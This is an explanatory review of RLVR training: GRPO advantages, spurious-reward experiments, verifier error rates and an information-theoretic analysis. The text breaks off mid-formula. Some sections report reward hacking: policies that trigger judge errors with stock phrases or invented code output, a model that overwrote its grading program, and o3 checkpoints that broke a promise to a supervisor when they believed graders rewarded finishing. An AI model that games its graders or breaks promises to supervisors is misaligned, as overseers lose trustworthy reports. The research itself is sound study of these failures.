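For mathematics and programming, developers can often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) instead of a reward model or rubric. The verifier compares the final answer with an answer key, or runs the program against tests, and marks the result 1 for right or 0 for wrong. Developers use this method to train reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer.

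### One training step

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break a step of RLVR into four stages. The policy writes a group of G answers to the same question, and the verifier gives each answer a mark r. Software then works out how each mark compares with the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

where std is the standard deviation. The result, A_i, is the advantage of answer i. Finally, the algorithm makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative one less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. This way of comparing answers comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the most common algorithm for RLVR.

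Suppose two of eight answers are right. The mean mark is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one were right, it would get +2.65 and the wrong ones −0.38, so a right answer has a larger effect when right answers are rarer.

If all eight answers are wrong, every mark equals the mean, every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the question. The same happens if all eight are right. A policy that solves a question 1% of the time will write eight wrong answers in 92% of its groups. In Rad and colleagues' mathematical model, a policy with a chance q of answering correctly learns from a perfect verifier at a speed proportional to

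[q(1 − q)]^(3/2),

which is about 127 times slower at q = 0.01 than at q = 0.5. If q is 0, it stays at 0. The model treats each question separately, so it leaves out any help that practice on easier questions gives with harder ones.

The single mark also applies to the whole answer, however long it is. Training therefore makes the model less likely to repeat a sound step from an answer that ends wrongly, and more likely to repeat a mistake from one that happens to end correctly. RLVR relies on sound steps leading to right answers more often than mistakes do.

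### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and its successors

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek presented DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it had made by training a base model with RLVR. A base model has learned only to predict text, and DeepSeek gave it no worked solutions to imitate. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the training raised accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems for American school students, from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised the figure to 86.7%.

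DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training, although the reward didn't depend on length. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) suggests that longer reasoning divides a problem into smaller steps and so reaches the right answer more often. The same training worked poorly on a smaller, 32-billion-parameter base model. The paper attributes this to the smaller model producing too little correct reasoning for the marks to reinforce. DeepSeek had more success with distillation, which trains a small model on solutions written by a stronger one.

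According to Gupta and Joshi, most open reasoning models were based on RLVR by autumn 2026. Researchers have changed the algorithm in several ways. One version, DAPO, discards groups whose marks are all the same. Another, Dr. GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the two right answers in the example above would get +0.75 and the six wrong ones −0.25.

Researchers have also extended RLVR to medicine, science and open-ended writing, where a judge with a rubric often gives the marks. Some methods need no answer key because they treat the policy's most common answer as correct. Others use no checker and reward the policy for giving the reference answer a high probability after its reasoning. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that accepts the most common answer only if it passes a proof check in Lean. For three models, this worked about as well as training with an answer key.

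### More reliable answers or new abilities

A rise in accuracy from 15.6% to 71.0% could mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or that it now reliably solves problems it used to solve only occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these possibilities in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k answers is right. They tested open models on mathematics, programming and questions about images, before and after RLVR.

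The trained models did better with one try, but the original models overtook them as the number of tries grew. With 128 tries per problem on Minerva, a set of mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems before training than after. In another experiment, training raised the share of training questions solved in one try (pass@1) from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 tries (pass@256) steadily fell.

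Training can raise a model's average success on one try while reducing the number of questions it can solve in many tries. Suppose a model solves each of two questions 10% of the time, and after training it solves one 90% of the time and the other never. Its average success on one try rises from 10% to 45%. With 128 tries, it would almost certainly have solved both before training, but would solve only one afterward. Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern on Minerva. After training, there were more questions that a model nearly always solved and fewer that it solved 10% or 20% of the time, but also more that it never solved.

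They concluded that RLVR had made models better at finding solutions the models could already write, without giving them new ways of reasoning. As further evidence, they showed that the original model gave a high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they tested this on only two problems. In contrast, a model distilled by training on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its original version at every number of tries.

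The gain on one try is still valuable to users. Pass@128 shows only that at least one of 128 answers is right, and a user would need a good verifier to find it.

Pass@k can also count lucky guesses. The 2025 paper on correct reasoning in base models notes that these models sometimes reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. It argues that RLVR favours correct reasoning even though the verifier checks only the answer. Suppose 40% of a model's attempts use sound reasoning, and that sound reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time and unsound reasoning 10% of the time. The average mark is 0.9 for sound reasoning and 0.1 for unsound reasoning, so training makes sound reasoning more common. In the starting mix, one in seven right answers comes from unsound reasoning and still gets the full mark.

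Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read some of the solutions. On the hardest school-level questions that each model could solve, they found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of the original model's 25 questions and 23 of the trained model's 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These samples are small, but the original models also overtook the trained ones on programming problems, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

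Guessing is a bigger problem when the policy itself answers from a short list. A policy that ignores its own reasoning will still be right a quarter of the time with four options and half the time with yes or no. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) recommends writing wrong options that match common misconceptions, so that flawed reasoning leads to a wrong answer more often.

### Longer training and new tasks

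Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training could change their result. Nvidia researchers reported in *ProRL* (2025) that it can. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. The trained model solved some tasks that the starting model had failed on every attempt. The starting model might have succeeded with many more attempts, so this result doesn't prove that it completely lacked the ability. But a skill that appears once in a million attempts is of little use, and training that makes it reliable is hard to distinguish from teaching a new skill.

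Newly generated problems provide another test because a model cannot have seen them before. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, on random calculations with five or ten steps. The model could already do single steps well. With accurate rewards, its average score rose above the original model's best of 16 attempts, which suggests that it had learned to combine the steps more reliably. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's average score did not pass its own best of 16. These results do not directly contradict Yue and colleagues, because 16 attempts are far fewer than the hundreds at which their original models did best.

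A higher score on a new task can also come from a shortcut. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (Alam and Rastogi, 2025) studied RLVR on two problems that each have a single best solution: choosing activities for a schedule and finding the longest rising sequence in a list of numbers. RLVR improved the scores, but often by reinforcing superficial rules of thumb instead of new strategies.

The written reasoning may or may not improve along with the answers. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), training on the hardest problems from the MATH collection raised accuracy from 11% to 56% and a measure of how much the reasoning affects the answer from 0.23 to 0.51. That measure fell on some other tasks. The paper suggests that the reasoning is more likely to improve when a task is hard enough to require it. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*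 (2026) found that RLVR changed which outputs models produced but not how they internally represented errors in arithmetic.

Two models with the same score may also gain very different amounts from the same training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of OLMo-2, an open model, from different points in its original training. Both solved 3.5% of a set of generated arithmetic problems. After the same RLVR with correct marks, the best run from one version reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. The marks were equally accurate, so much of the result depended on what each version had learned before RLVR.

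### Training on coin tosses

The strongest reason for caution about crediting the marks for a model's improvement is an experiment in which they contained no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with five kinds of mark and tested it on MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 problems. The model solved 49.4% of the set before training. The table shows its gains in percentage points with each kind of mark, including those on AIME 2024 where the paper's text gives them.

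| An answer gets a mark of 1 if … | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| It is correct | +29.1 | +15.3 |
| It matches the original model's most common answer | +27.1 | – |
| It matches a particular wrong answer | +24.1 | +10.2 |
| A coin toss comes up heads | +21.4 | +10.2 |
| It has something in the box for the final answer | +13.8 | +10.3 |

On MATH-500, training with random marks, where each answer was equally likely to get a 1 or a 0, produced almost three-quarters of the gain from training with correct marks. Giving a 1 to 70%, 30% or even 0.1% of answers at random also led to large gains, though at different speeds. When every answer got a 0, the model did not change, as the formula predicts.

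Other model families gained little or became worse. Correct marks clearly improved two versions of OLMo2, while random marks left their performance roughly unchanged. Random marks did not help the Llama models either. This matters because 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy use a Qwen model.

When most of a model's answers are right, most of the answers that random marks reward are right, and so are most of those they penalise. GRPO subtracts the group mean, so the average advantage under random marks is 0 for both right and wrong answers. When training on random marks helps, something other than the marks must therefore favour the right answers.

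### Clipping

GRPO usually makes several small updates from the same batch of answers. To keep the policy from changing too much, it uses clipping, which stops pushing up a token's probability once it has risen by more than a set proportion, often 20%. This limit affects tokens unevenly. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a token with a probability of 0.85 can never reach the limit, which would be 1.02, but a token with a probability of 0.5 reaches it at 0.6. Without clipping, random pushes up and down would cancel out on average, but with it they tend to strengthen whatever the model already does most.

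Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code, far more often than in the others. Training on random marks raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. Starting each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the model's accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training, but cut the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

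Code cannot be the whole explanation, because the model still made the full gain on MATH-500 when the researchers rewarded a particular wrong answer only if it contained no Python. In June 2025, they left the exact mechanism open, but their February 2026 revision of the paper attributes the gains from random marks to clipping.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. In their training runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the rest of the learning signal was at least 17 times larger than clipping's contribution. This calculation is not decisive, because it compares the sizes of the two signals and ignores their direction. When the marks are random, the larger signal averages out to zero, while a small bias from clipping can build up over many steps.

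Their experiments are stronger evidence. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Shao and colleagues had found no reliable improvement without clipping, but their results also varied widely between runs, and some runs improved by chance. Clipping may make the gain more reliable, but a model can improve without it.

### Memory

Wu and colleagues think that Qwen models had already seen the test questions. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. It also gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. The Qwen model's completion rate was zero on a set of problems from May 2025, after its release. If a model has memorised a solution, training can improve its score by making it more likely to recall that solution.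 *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that such training switches Qwen2.5 from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

On the random calculations, which the model could not have memorised, random rewards produced no reliable gain and reversed rewards quickly ruined the model's performance. Only accurate rewards led to steady improvement. The comparison with MATH-500 is imperfect because the calculations used a more informative reward than a right/wrong mark. Their answers were often long decimals that the model almost never got exactly right, so Wu and colleagues gave a reward between 0 and 1 depending on how close the answer was.

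Memorization also cannot explain every case. Mao and colleagues saw gains from random marks on newly generated arithmetic problems, though they used OLMo-2 instead of Qwen.

### The strength of the model

Chen and colleagues argue that strong models benefit most because random marks do them less harm. They define the harm as the credit that right answers lose compared with correct marking. For a group of G answers, n of them right, its average is

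n(G − n) / G.

With 16 answers, the loss is 4 if eight are right and 1.75 if either 14 or two are right. Since the loss is the same for 14 and two, the formula alone does not explain why weak models gain less. Chen and colleagues add that a strong model has fewer wrong answers for random marks to reward. This explains why random marks might not damage a strong model, but not why they improve it.

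To show that the effect is not limited to Qwen, Chen and colleagues trained a Llama model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Without clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps of training on random marks, then collapsed after about 150. Memory could still have contributed to the gain, since they report that the original Llama model and DeepSeek-R1 had both seen MATH-500 problems. But a smaller Qwen model that had probably seen them too gained less, so having seen the problems is not enough on its own to produce a gain this large.

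Mao and colleagues tested whether the quality of the answers explains the gains. They trained two versions of OLMo-2 on the same answers with the same random marks. One version had completed only its general training, and the other had also had a little training on higher-quality and more specialised text. They trained each version 16 times on each set of answers.

| Who wrote the answers | Version trained | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best run |
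|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from the same material, so the difference must come partly from the model itself. The researchers also tried replacing the questions with random tokens while keeping an instruction to solve a mathematics problem step by step. One of 32 runs with a later OLMo-2 version raised its accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. The instruction contained no mathematics to learn, so training must have made the model better at using skills it already had.

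The best runs make the training method look much better than it is. The average gain with the earlier version's answers was only 4.5 points. One run reached 80%, but a developer could identify it only by testing all 16 on problems with known answers. The developer would then still be using correct marks to choose among the finished models.

### How much of the gain to credit to the marks

If random marks raise a score by 21.4 points and correct marks raise it by 29.1, the information in the correct marks may account for as little as 7.7 points of the gain. This comparison is rough because correct marks might have produced the first 21 points more reliably or in a different way. Shao and colleagues found evidence for the second possibility. When trained with correct marks, the model at first used code in a larger share of its answers, then in a smaller share as it got better at reasoning in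 ordinary language.

A low starting score can also make training look more useful than it is. Wu and colleagues found that the base Qwen models did much worse when the software formatted each question as a chat. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain on MATH-500 only brought it up to the score it already got without that format before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a similar objection to several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*. They argue that a trained model should at least beat what the original model can do with just a better prompt.

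Correct marks have a clearer advantage on problems that a model cannot have seen. On AIME 2025, whose questions appeared after the models' training data ended, they did clearly better than the alternatives, which changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Results on random calculations showed the same pattern. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause of the gains from random marks unresolved, because the competing studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. But all three explanations depend on something the model had before this training, whether a useful habit, a remembered solution or a high rate of right answers.

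The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends that researchers test new methods on several model families and include training on random marks as a control. The same control would suit an oracle that marked a policy's answers right or wrong. To tell how much the oracle's verdicts had contributed, its operators would need to compare the trained policy with one trained on random marks, using new problems.

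## What happens in training when the verifier is wrong

Random marks are an extreme case. The verifiers that developers use for RLVR get most marks right, but they all make errors, and the policy learns from the wrong marks too. Gupta and Joshi surveyed 58 studies of such errors and concluded that the damage depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can learn to trigger its errors.

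### How rules, test suites and judges err

Rules that compare a final answer with an answer key mostly err by rejecting right answers, such as "0.5" when the key has "1/2". On mathematics problems, at least 99% of the answers these rules accept are right, but the rules also reject 7% to 14% of right answers. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of right answers. The share rejected also depends on the software's settings. In one audit, four set-ups of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the key.

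Test suites more often accept wrong programs, because they try a program on only a few inputs. When researchers expanded HumanEval, a set of programming problems, to 80 times as many tests, measured success rates fell by as much as 19% to 29%. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two collections of software repair tasks, in which the tests for 25% to 28.5% of the tasks accepted a wrong fix. The auditor searched automatically for wrong fixes that would pass, so an ordinary wrong fix would probably pass less often.

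Model judges tend to accept too much, though there are exceptions. These are three of the results that Gupta and Joshi collected, with J calculated from them:

| Verifier | TPR | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-matching rule on MATH-500 | 0.896 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Language model on MATH-500 | 0.838 | 0.336 | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model, on data with artificially corrupted answers | 0.608 | 0.020 | 0.59 |

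Some judges accept answers that contain no solution. In one study, Llama-3-70B passed answers consisting only of a symbol or a stock opening phrase 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o passed them 14.6% of the time.

### Why J sets the direction of learning

Suppose that errors are random, so the chance of a wrong mark depends only on whether the answer is right. A right answer then earns an average mark equal to the TPR, and a wrong answer earns the FPR. If the policy answers correctly with probability q, the average mark in a group is FPR + Jq. GRPO subtracts this average and divides by the standard deviation of the marks, σ, so the average advantages are

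right answers: (1 − q)J/σ

wrong answers: −qJ/σ.

The gap between them is J/σ. In the model of Rad and colleagues, q therefore changes at a speed proportional to

(J/σ)·[q(1 − q)]².

For a perfect verifier, J is 1 and σ is the square root of q(1 − q), which gives the simpler formula for error-free marks. Training makes right answers more common if J is positive and wrong answers more common if J is negative. If J is 0, the marks don't push the policy either way on average.

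To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems and changed some of the marks at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems. The table gives averages over five runs.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
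| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The policy improved when J was positive, hardly changed at 0 and almost stopped solving problems at −0.1. Of the two verifiers with a J of 0.3, the one that accepted wrong programs did more harm than the one that rejected right ones, and the formula explains why. When only 13% of answers are right, a verifier that accepts 70% of wrong answers produces marks that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to correctness. This raises σ and makes learning about 2.3 times slower than with the verifier that rejects 70% of right answers.

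Rad and colleagues argue that random errors change the rate of learning but not its eventual result, and estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed. Their formula gives that figure for a question the policy gets right half the time. If the policy is already right 99% of the time and the verifier makes both kinds of error equally often, learning is almost nine times slower. Their runs ended too early to show whether the policies trained on noisy marks would have caught up. With a KL penalty, those policies would not catch up even in theory, because a lower J weakens the effect of the marks relative to the penalty.

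### How much random error training can absorb

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the marks on every answer to a random 40% of questions, so J was 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when all the marks were correct. When they reversed the marks for half of the questions, J was 0 and training failed.

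This result may overstate how useful noisy marks are. In another experiment, the same researchers rewarded phrases that are common in careful reasoning, without checking the answers. The model reached 70.21% before its answers grew too long and its score fell. Most of the gain on this test therefore required no information about which answers were right. Noisy marks may do more harm to a model with weaker reasoning to build on. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in this study when the marks were reversed on 30% of questions, although J was 0.4 and the formula predicts only slower learning.

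It also matters which marks are wrong together. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, point out that reversing every mark in a group turns each advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

(1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A,

which still points the right way when p is below one half. Reversing single marks can do more damage. Eight right answers normally teach the policy nothing, and this is still true if all eight marks are reversed. If only one is reversed, that right answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38, so the policy learns from a difference that does not exist.

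Their experiments with Qwen3 8B on Python problems fit this explanation. The best score was 0.900 with correct marks, 0.891 when the marks were reversed for 10% of groups, and 0.864 when they were reversed for 10% of individual answers. The last figure comes from only two runs. Lv and colleagues had instead assumed that errors on individual answers would hardly matter.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the test suite with a language model that predicted whether each program would pass its tests. The policy's score rose from 0.487 to 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier, but only to 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Each final score comes from a single run.

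### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Unlike random errors, systematic errors depend on something in the answer, such as its format or a particular word, so a policy can learn to trigger them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted such errors in an otherwise perfect verifier and trained two small open models on sums of long decimal numbers.

In one version, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a certain word associated with programming. Training with a perfect verifier raised the share of right answers from about 20% to 85.6%, but with the planted error the share ended at 0.6%. The policy learned to write program code it could not run and then invent the output, rather than just add the word to its usual solution. When the planted word was instead a polite way to open a reply, the policy added it to mostly sound arithmetic, and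 accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. By then nearly every answer got full marks, so the policy had little left to learn from.

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by what they call the conditional advantage of a trigger,

C = average of A* over the answers that contain the trigger,

where A* is the advantage an answer would get from a perfect verifier. C is negative if answers with the trigger tend to be worse than the others. When they tested many three-word phrases as triggers, common phrases with a negative C led to collapse and common phrases with a positive C to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative C mostly died out before they could do harm, while rare ones with a positive C could spread along with the right answers.

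A verifier's initial error rate is a poor guide to how well it will work during training. Suppose a trigger appears in 5% of wrong answers and the verifier makes no other errors. Its FPR is 0.05 and its J is 0.95, better than any verifier in the first table. If the policy learns to put the trigger in every answer, the FPR rises to 1 and J falls to 0, which a developer who measured J only before training would miss.

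A verifier with fewer errors can do more harm. When the researchers deliberately made the verifier accept answers slightly above or below the right number, training reached a plateau. They then made it accept near misses on one side only, which removed half of the errors. The policies ended up worse, especially OLMo3-7B, probably because training now pushed them to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

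Systematic false rejections are usually less harmful, because the policy can learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected almost all correct answers. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to write repetitive English text that the language detector did not recognise as English. Both models then improved at arithmetic, but later than usual.

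### Collapse with real verifiers

Gupta and Joshi describe cases in which the judge made errors that nobody had planted. In one, a policy learned that its language model judge accepted a stock opening phrase, and 94% of its outputs became that phrase. In another, five of ten training runs collapsed even though the judge gave only yes/no verdicts on mathematics solutions. Most of the outputs that the judge wrongly accepted were empty.

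*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that a verifier that does better on a fixed test can do worse in training. Language-model verifiers recognised correct mathematics answers more accurately than rule-based ones, but the models being trained learned to exploit the language-model verifiers. Those that wrote out their judgment were more vulnerable than those that only classified the answer. *Gaia2* (2026), which describes a benchmark for AI agents, similarly reports that an agent in training learned to fill its actions with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the judge and led it to accept failed attempts. Adding a check on the style of the agent's output stopped this.

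Some real errors are harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* examined training on Python problems whose tests let some wrong programs through. These errors raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.2 points, and they did not become more common over 800 steps. The policy apparently never learned to trigger them. A stronger policy might, so a verifier that was safe for one policy may not be safe for its successor.

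The policy can do the most damage when it can change the verifier itself. In one experiment, Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, could overwrite the program that graded its code. It eventually did so in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. Models can also learn to cheat from each other. Researchers trained six models on another model's solutions, only 1.2% of which involved cheating on the tests. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

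### The majority answer as the answer key

Treating the policy's most common answer as correct can improve the policy even when that answer is often wrong, because most of the marks can still be right. Suppose the right answer is 12 and eight attempts give 7, 7, 7, 3, 5, 9, 10 and 20. The three attempts that gave 7 wrongly get a 1, but the other five correctly get a 0. In one study, only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start of training, but 92% of the marks were right. Training on these marks raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%.

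He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show where such training leads. If a share p of the policy's answers match the majority, one round of updates can raise that share to at most

p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

where β is the strength of the KL penalty. With β = 1, a share of 40% could grow to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the majority is right, so the policy simply becomes more certain of its first preference.

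On about 17,000 mathematics problems, the method at first did as well as training with an answer key. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Even the most stable of the many settings the researchers tried collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, but training on 512 or more did not. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) offers a reason. A change that affects all answers alike, such as a preference for a certain format or value, gains support from every problem, while a change specific to one problem gains support only from that problem. Training did not collapse when the researchers removed the shared change, but it did when they restored the change.

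Training can do damage that the average score doesn't show. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of three models that lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems during training and learned to solve only 0.7%, even though their accuracy on one try stayed level or rose.

A little outside checking restored most of the benefit. With the method that accepts the majority answer only after a proof check in Lean, one model averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when trained with an answer key. Lean had to check only one answer per question. In another study, supplying correct answers to 20% of the problems prevented collapse if the researchers chose the problems where the majority was most likely to mislead, but not if they chose at random. Even a checker with a precision of only 25% to 39% helped. Using its verdicts to give some votes more weight beat ordinary majority voting in all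 15 comparisons, though discarding every answer it rejected made the results worse.

### Remedies and the errors they were tested on

If a developer knows the error rates, the marks can be corrected in much the same way as a judge's pass rate:

corrected mark = (mark − FPR) / J.

With this correction, right answers receive an average mark of 1 and wrong answers an average of 0. GRPO would cancel the correction when it rescales the marks, so the developer has to apply it after the rescaling. The correction magnifies chance variation when J is small. It also assumes that the verifier is equally likely to err on every wrong answer, which is untrue when the error can be exploited.

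Other remedies change the verifier, the data or the policy. The table shows results that Gupta and Joshi report.

| Remedy | Error in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the learning signal for the estimated share of right answers rejected | Rejection of right answers in certain formats | Accuracy of 31.2%, against 20.4% without it |
| Ask a small model about answers that the rule rejected | Right answers rejected by a rule | Gain of 2.6 to 2.8 points |
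| Retrain the judge on known triggers | Outputs that fool a judge | Prevented all eight collapses, but new triggers still worked 9% to 31% of the time |
| Repair the 18 worst test suites | Wrong programs accepted | Removed about half of the wrong acceptances |
| Reduce the reward when the policy's internal activity suggests a shortcut | Overwriting the grading program | Cheating fell from 99.9% to 24.9% of attempts |

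As another remedy, Egashira and colleagues used a perfect verifier for some of the training steps. Using it for one step in ten meant that runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing collapse took one step in two. The policy usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The flawed verifier then accepted everything, so the policy learned only from the perfect one. A slow but reliable source of verdicts could therefore help, though using it for half of the steps may be impractical.

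Nobody has shown that the same remedy works against random, systematic and exploitable errors. The correction for known error rates, for example, failed when the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes. Only seven of the 58 studies tested a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

The evidence on training as a whole is narrow too. The studies used Qwen models in 44 of 46 cases and rarely trained policies with more than 32 billion parameters. Most tasks were mathematical, and several of the main results come from a single run. Researchers have hardly studied how verifier errors affect the training of agents that carry out long tasks, apart from isolated reports such as the one in *Gaia2*.

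### Siding with the grader

Besides learning a single trick that exploits a verifier, a model could learn a general habit of working out what its grader rewards and producing that. Researchers call this reward-seeking. Developers can't detect the habit from scores as long as the grader rewards what they intended, because a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one give the same answers.

Apollo Research, a safety organisation, and OpenAI found a way to separate the two. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, made two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward a certain feature and that the developer prefers its opposite. The other learned the reverse. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the accompanying blog post, defines the measure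 as

grader gap = (rate of the feature when the grader favours it) − (rate of the feature when the developer favours it).

A large positive gap means the model follows the grader. A model that just copied whatever the articles mentioned would show no gap, because each belief about the grader comes with an opposite belief about the developer.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run. On 14 coding tests involving harmless features such as quotation mark style, later versions sided more with the grader against users and developers. The gap changed much less across versions when the conflict was between two parties other than the grader.

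Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then found that it could not finish the task without the tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if it believed graders reward finishing | Broke it if it believed graders reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was the more honest of the two when it believed that honesty would be rewarded. A developer who tested it only in that situation would have concluded that training had improved its character.

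These versions had received no safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The trend was also stronger in some coding tests than in others, and the honesty comparison covers only one early and one late version. But the measure gave the expected result when Højmark and colleagues applied it to an open OpenAI model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. The average gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

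A more accurate verifier would remove errors that a model could exploit, but it might not prevent reward-seeking, since a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward still earns full marks. Penalising a particular bad behaviour may not help either, because the model may learn only that graders check for it.

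## How much information verdicts carry and what else they can pass on

A right/wrong mark is about as short as a message can be, yet a model trained on enough of them can learn to solve mathematics problems or just to get good marks from its grader. The case for a low-bandwidth oracle depends on short messages being safe. Testing that requires measuring how much information verdicts carry, both singly and in large numbers.

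### Counting in bits

Information theory measures a message by how much uncertainty it removes. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. If "yes" has probability p, the average information in the answer is its entropy,

H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p).

A yes/no verdict carries an average of 1 bit of information when both answers are equally likely, 0.81 bits when the chance of "yes" is one in four, and 0.08 bits when it is one in a hundred. Someone who already expects "no" learns very little from hearing it.

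Ten reliable yes/no answers can single out one of 1,024 options, because each well-chosen question halves the list. If random errors flip 10% of the answers, each answer conveys at most 0.53 bits (1 − H(0.1), where H is binary entropy) instead of 1, and the same search needs at least 19 answers. Scores can convey more than yes/no answers, up to 6.7 bits for a whole number from 0 to 100. But GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores in Landesberg's test, which limits each score to about 4.3 bits.

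Entropy counts noise as well as useful information. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit but carries no information about whether a policy's answer is right. Suppose 20% of answers are right, and a verifier accepts 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. Before the verdict, the uncertainty about whether an answer is right is 0.72 bits. The verdict removes 0.36 bits on average, so even this fairly good verifier leaves half of the uncertainty.

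The choice of question matters just as much. Finding a random eight-digit code takes 27 yes/no answers if each question halves the remaining possibilities, but about 50 million on average if each question can only test one complete code. Training on right/wrong marks resembles the slow method, but it works because the model's guesses are far better than random.

### What one mark can teach

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* set a limit on how much a model can learn from each mark. The argument covers policy-gradient methods, a family that includes GRPO. In these methods, the change to the model after one answer is

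G = S·A,

where A is the advantage and S is the change that would make this answer more likely. S depends on the model and on the answer it wrote. Only A depends on what the verifier rewards. If R is the verifier's unknown rule for giving rewards, then

I(G; R) ≤ H(A),

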